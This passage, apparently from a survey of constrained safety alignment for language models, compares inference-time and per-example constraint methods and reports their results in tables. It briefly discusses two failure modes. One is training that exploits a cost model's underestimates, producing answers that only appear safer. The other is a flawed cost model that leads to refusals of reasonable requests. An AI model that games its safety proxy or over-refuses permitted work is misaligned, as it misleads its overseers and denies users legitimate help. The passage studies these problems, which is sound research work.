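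In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) align a language model without retraining it. Their method, LARA, finds λ by binary search on a small set of prompts. It can then draw several answers from the unchanged model for each user's prompt and return the one with the highest r − λc. The operator still chooses the safety budget, and can change it by repeating the short search. Chittepu and colleagues report that LARA improves the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness and performs nearly as well as methods that retrain the model.

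The multiplier λ may be wrong if the calibration prompts differ from those that users enter. If dangerous requests are more common among users' prompts, the same λ will allow a higher average cost. Picking the best of several answers also differs from sampling from the policy in the formula, so an operator should measure the actual cost as well.

### How recent methods choose the number

Other recent work improves the training method and leaves the threshold to the designer. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They train one model on helpfulness comparisons, then use it to train a second on harmlessness comparisons, with a multiplier linking the two. This takes two models instead of the three in Safe RLHF.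 Their theory sets the threshold to 0 for simplicity.

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also leaves the threshold on average harmfulness to the user, and uses the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all their rounds. It also caps the multiplier, which is equivalent to a linear penalty for relaxing the limit if the limit can't be met.

Chittepu and colleagues describe two earlier methods from their group that instead change what the threshold applies to. HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the limit on average cost with a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. Both methods address the problem that a good average can mask a few very harmful answers, but they still depend on a learned cost.

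### A limit for every training example

Hounie and colleagues (2026) address the same problem by giving every training example its own limit. They use supervised training rather than reinforcement learning, so the model learns from a fixed set of prompts and answers and is not scored on answers it generates itself.

They tested the method on three tasks with small models:

- In the safety task, a 7-billion-parameter model had to stay close to a helpful but unsafe reference model. For each harmful prompt, the probability of a refusal had to be above one threshold, and for each harmless prompt it had to be below another.
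- In the tool-calling task, models with about 1 billion parameters had to choose between answering directly, asking a follow-up question, calling a tool and reporting that no suitable tool was available. The correct choice had to be likely enough and each wrong one unlikely enough.
- In the re-ranking task, a model had to prefer short passages of text while scoring the relevant passage above each irrelevant one by a set margin.

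A probability of refusal is easier to interpret than a learned cost, but the designer must trust the labels that mark prompts as harmful. The next table gives the average constraint loss over the worst 5 per cent of test examples (lower is better).

| Task | Fixed penalty | Limit on the average | Limit on every example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Tool calling | 16 | 18 | 9.4 |
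| Re-ranking | 105 | 120 | 2.4 |

On the re-ranking task, tightening the limit on the average or raising the fixed penalty barely reduced the largest violations. A designer who worries about the worst cases therefore can't rely on a stricter limit on the average.

Hounie and colleagues add that limits on every example also gave a better average objective on all three tasks. Their figures show this for safety and re-ranking, but on tool calling the objective was 7.5 with limits on every example and 7 with the average limit (lower is better), a difference within the margin of error. The improvement on the other two tasks is surprising, because a model that meets a limit on every example also meets it on average. Exact optimisation under the same limit on the average could therefore never give a worse objective on the training data, so the gain must come from how the models train or how well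 they generalise.

Hounie and colleagues allow each limit to be relaxed, with a quadratic penalty, so that a few examples that cannot meet their limits do not dominate training. The next table shows the effect on the safety task. The first column of numbers is the KL divergence from the helpful reference model on ordinary instructions, and the second is the share of answers that the released cost model rated harmless on a separate set of safety-test prompts.

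| Method | KL divergence | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 1.9 | 71% |
| Average limit (−0.32) | 0.37 | 53% |
| Average limit (−0.24) | 5 | 78% |
| Every example, no relaxation | 0.20 | 96% |
| Every example, price of 20 | 0.12 | 77% |
| Every example, price of 10 | 0.087 | 60% |

With a penalty weight of 20, relaxation kept the model much closer to the reference than the second average limit did, for about the same share of harmless answers, although the share under that average limit varied by about 30 percentage points between runs. But relaxation also made the model less safe than it could have been, since the strict version reached 96 per cent harmless answers. Halving the weight to 10 raised the share of harmful answers by another 17 points. A quadratic penalty usually has this effect, because it loosens even limits that the model could meet.

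In another test, the strict version refused all the harmful prompts. Its win rate on ordinary instructions, adjusted for answer length, fell by 5 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for average limits and other methods at the same refusal rate. The 5 per cent loss seems small enough that a safety requirement need not be relaxed.

Relaxation looks more useful on the other tasks. In tool calling, it matched or improved on the strict version for every type of prompt. In re-ranking, a relaxation penalty of 10 lowered a length-weighted ranking measure to 171, compared with 176 for the looser of two strict margins, while a standard relevance measure fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. Hounie and colleagues treat the penalty as a setting to tune, and these results suggest tuning it separately for each task.

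### When the cost model is wrong

If the cost model scores answers 1 point too low on average, a limit of −3 is effectively a limit of −2. In general, the effective limit is the chosen limit d plus the average amount by which the cost model underestimates cost. That average depends on which answers the language model gives, so the effective limit can change during training even if d stays fixed.

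Suppose the delivery robot's cost model is right about routes B and C but gives route A a cost of 4 instead of 8. With a limit of 3, the robot always takes route B, so the error has no effect. With a limit of 3.5, it takes route A half the time. Its estimated cost is then 3.5 but its true cost is 5.5, and the change looks like a success because the reward rises to 9. Language model training likewise favours high-reward answers whose cost the model underestimates. Proxy points may therefore exist for cost models too, and a limit stricter than the cost model can reliably measure may produce answers that only appear safer.

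Huang and colleagues prove that the shortfall in safety is at most proportional to the error of the safety model. However, they measure that error on the reference model's answers, and the trained model may give very different ones. The proof also assumes that the best policy under the true scores meets the margins under the estimated ones, an assumption that Du and colleagues consider hard to verify.

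A cost model that scores safe answers as unsafe makes the limit stricter than the designer intended. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises the cost model of Dai and colleagues for having to rank one of two harmless answers as more costly, and for penalising certain words whatever the context. It gives two answers labelled "safe" that this model scored as unsafe (0.80 and 0.70) and its own cost model scored as safe (0.05 and 0.35). A language model trained against a cost model with such errors will probably refuse some reasonable requests. But two examples can't show how common the problem is, and the safety labels in Safe RLHF should push the scores of both harmless answers in a pair below zero, even if one ranks above the other.

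The released cost model trained on data from all three rounds classified test answers as safe or harmful with 86 per cent accuracy. Hounie and colleagues used it to produce their figure of 96 per cent harmless answers, which is therefore more useful for comparing methods than for estimating actual harm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises developers to check a finished system with new human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests, because a high reward-model score isn't enough. The same advice applies to a low score from a cost model.

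Dai and colleagues retrained the cost model in each round on the current model's answers, which corrects some errors but changes the scale of the cost scores. A designer can avoid depending on that scale by limiting the share of harmful answers to a given set of prompts. People label a sample of the trained model's answers, and she adjusts the score limit until the share is low enough. If they found 25 harmful answers among 1,000, the true share would probably lie between about 1.5 and 3.5 per cent, not counting labelling mistakes.
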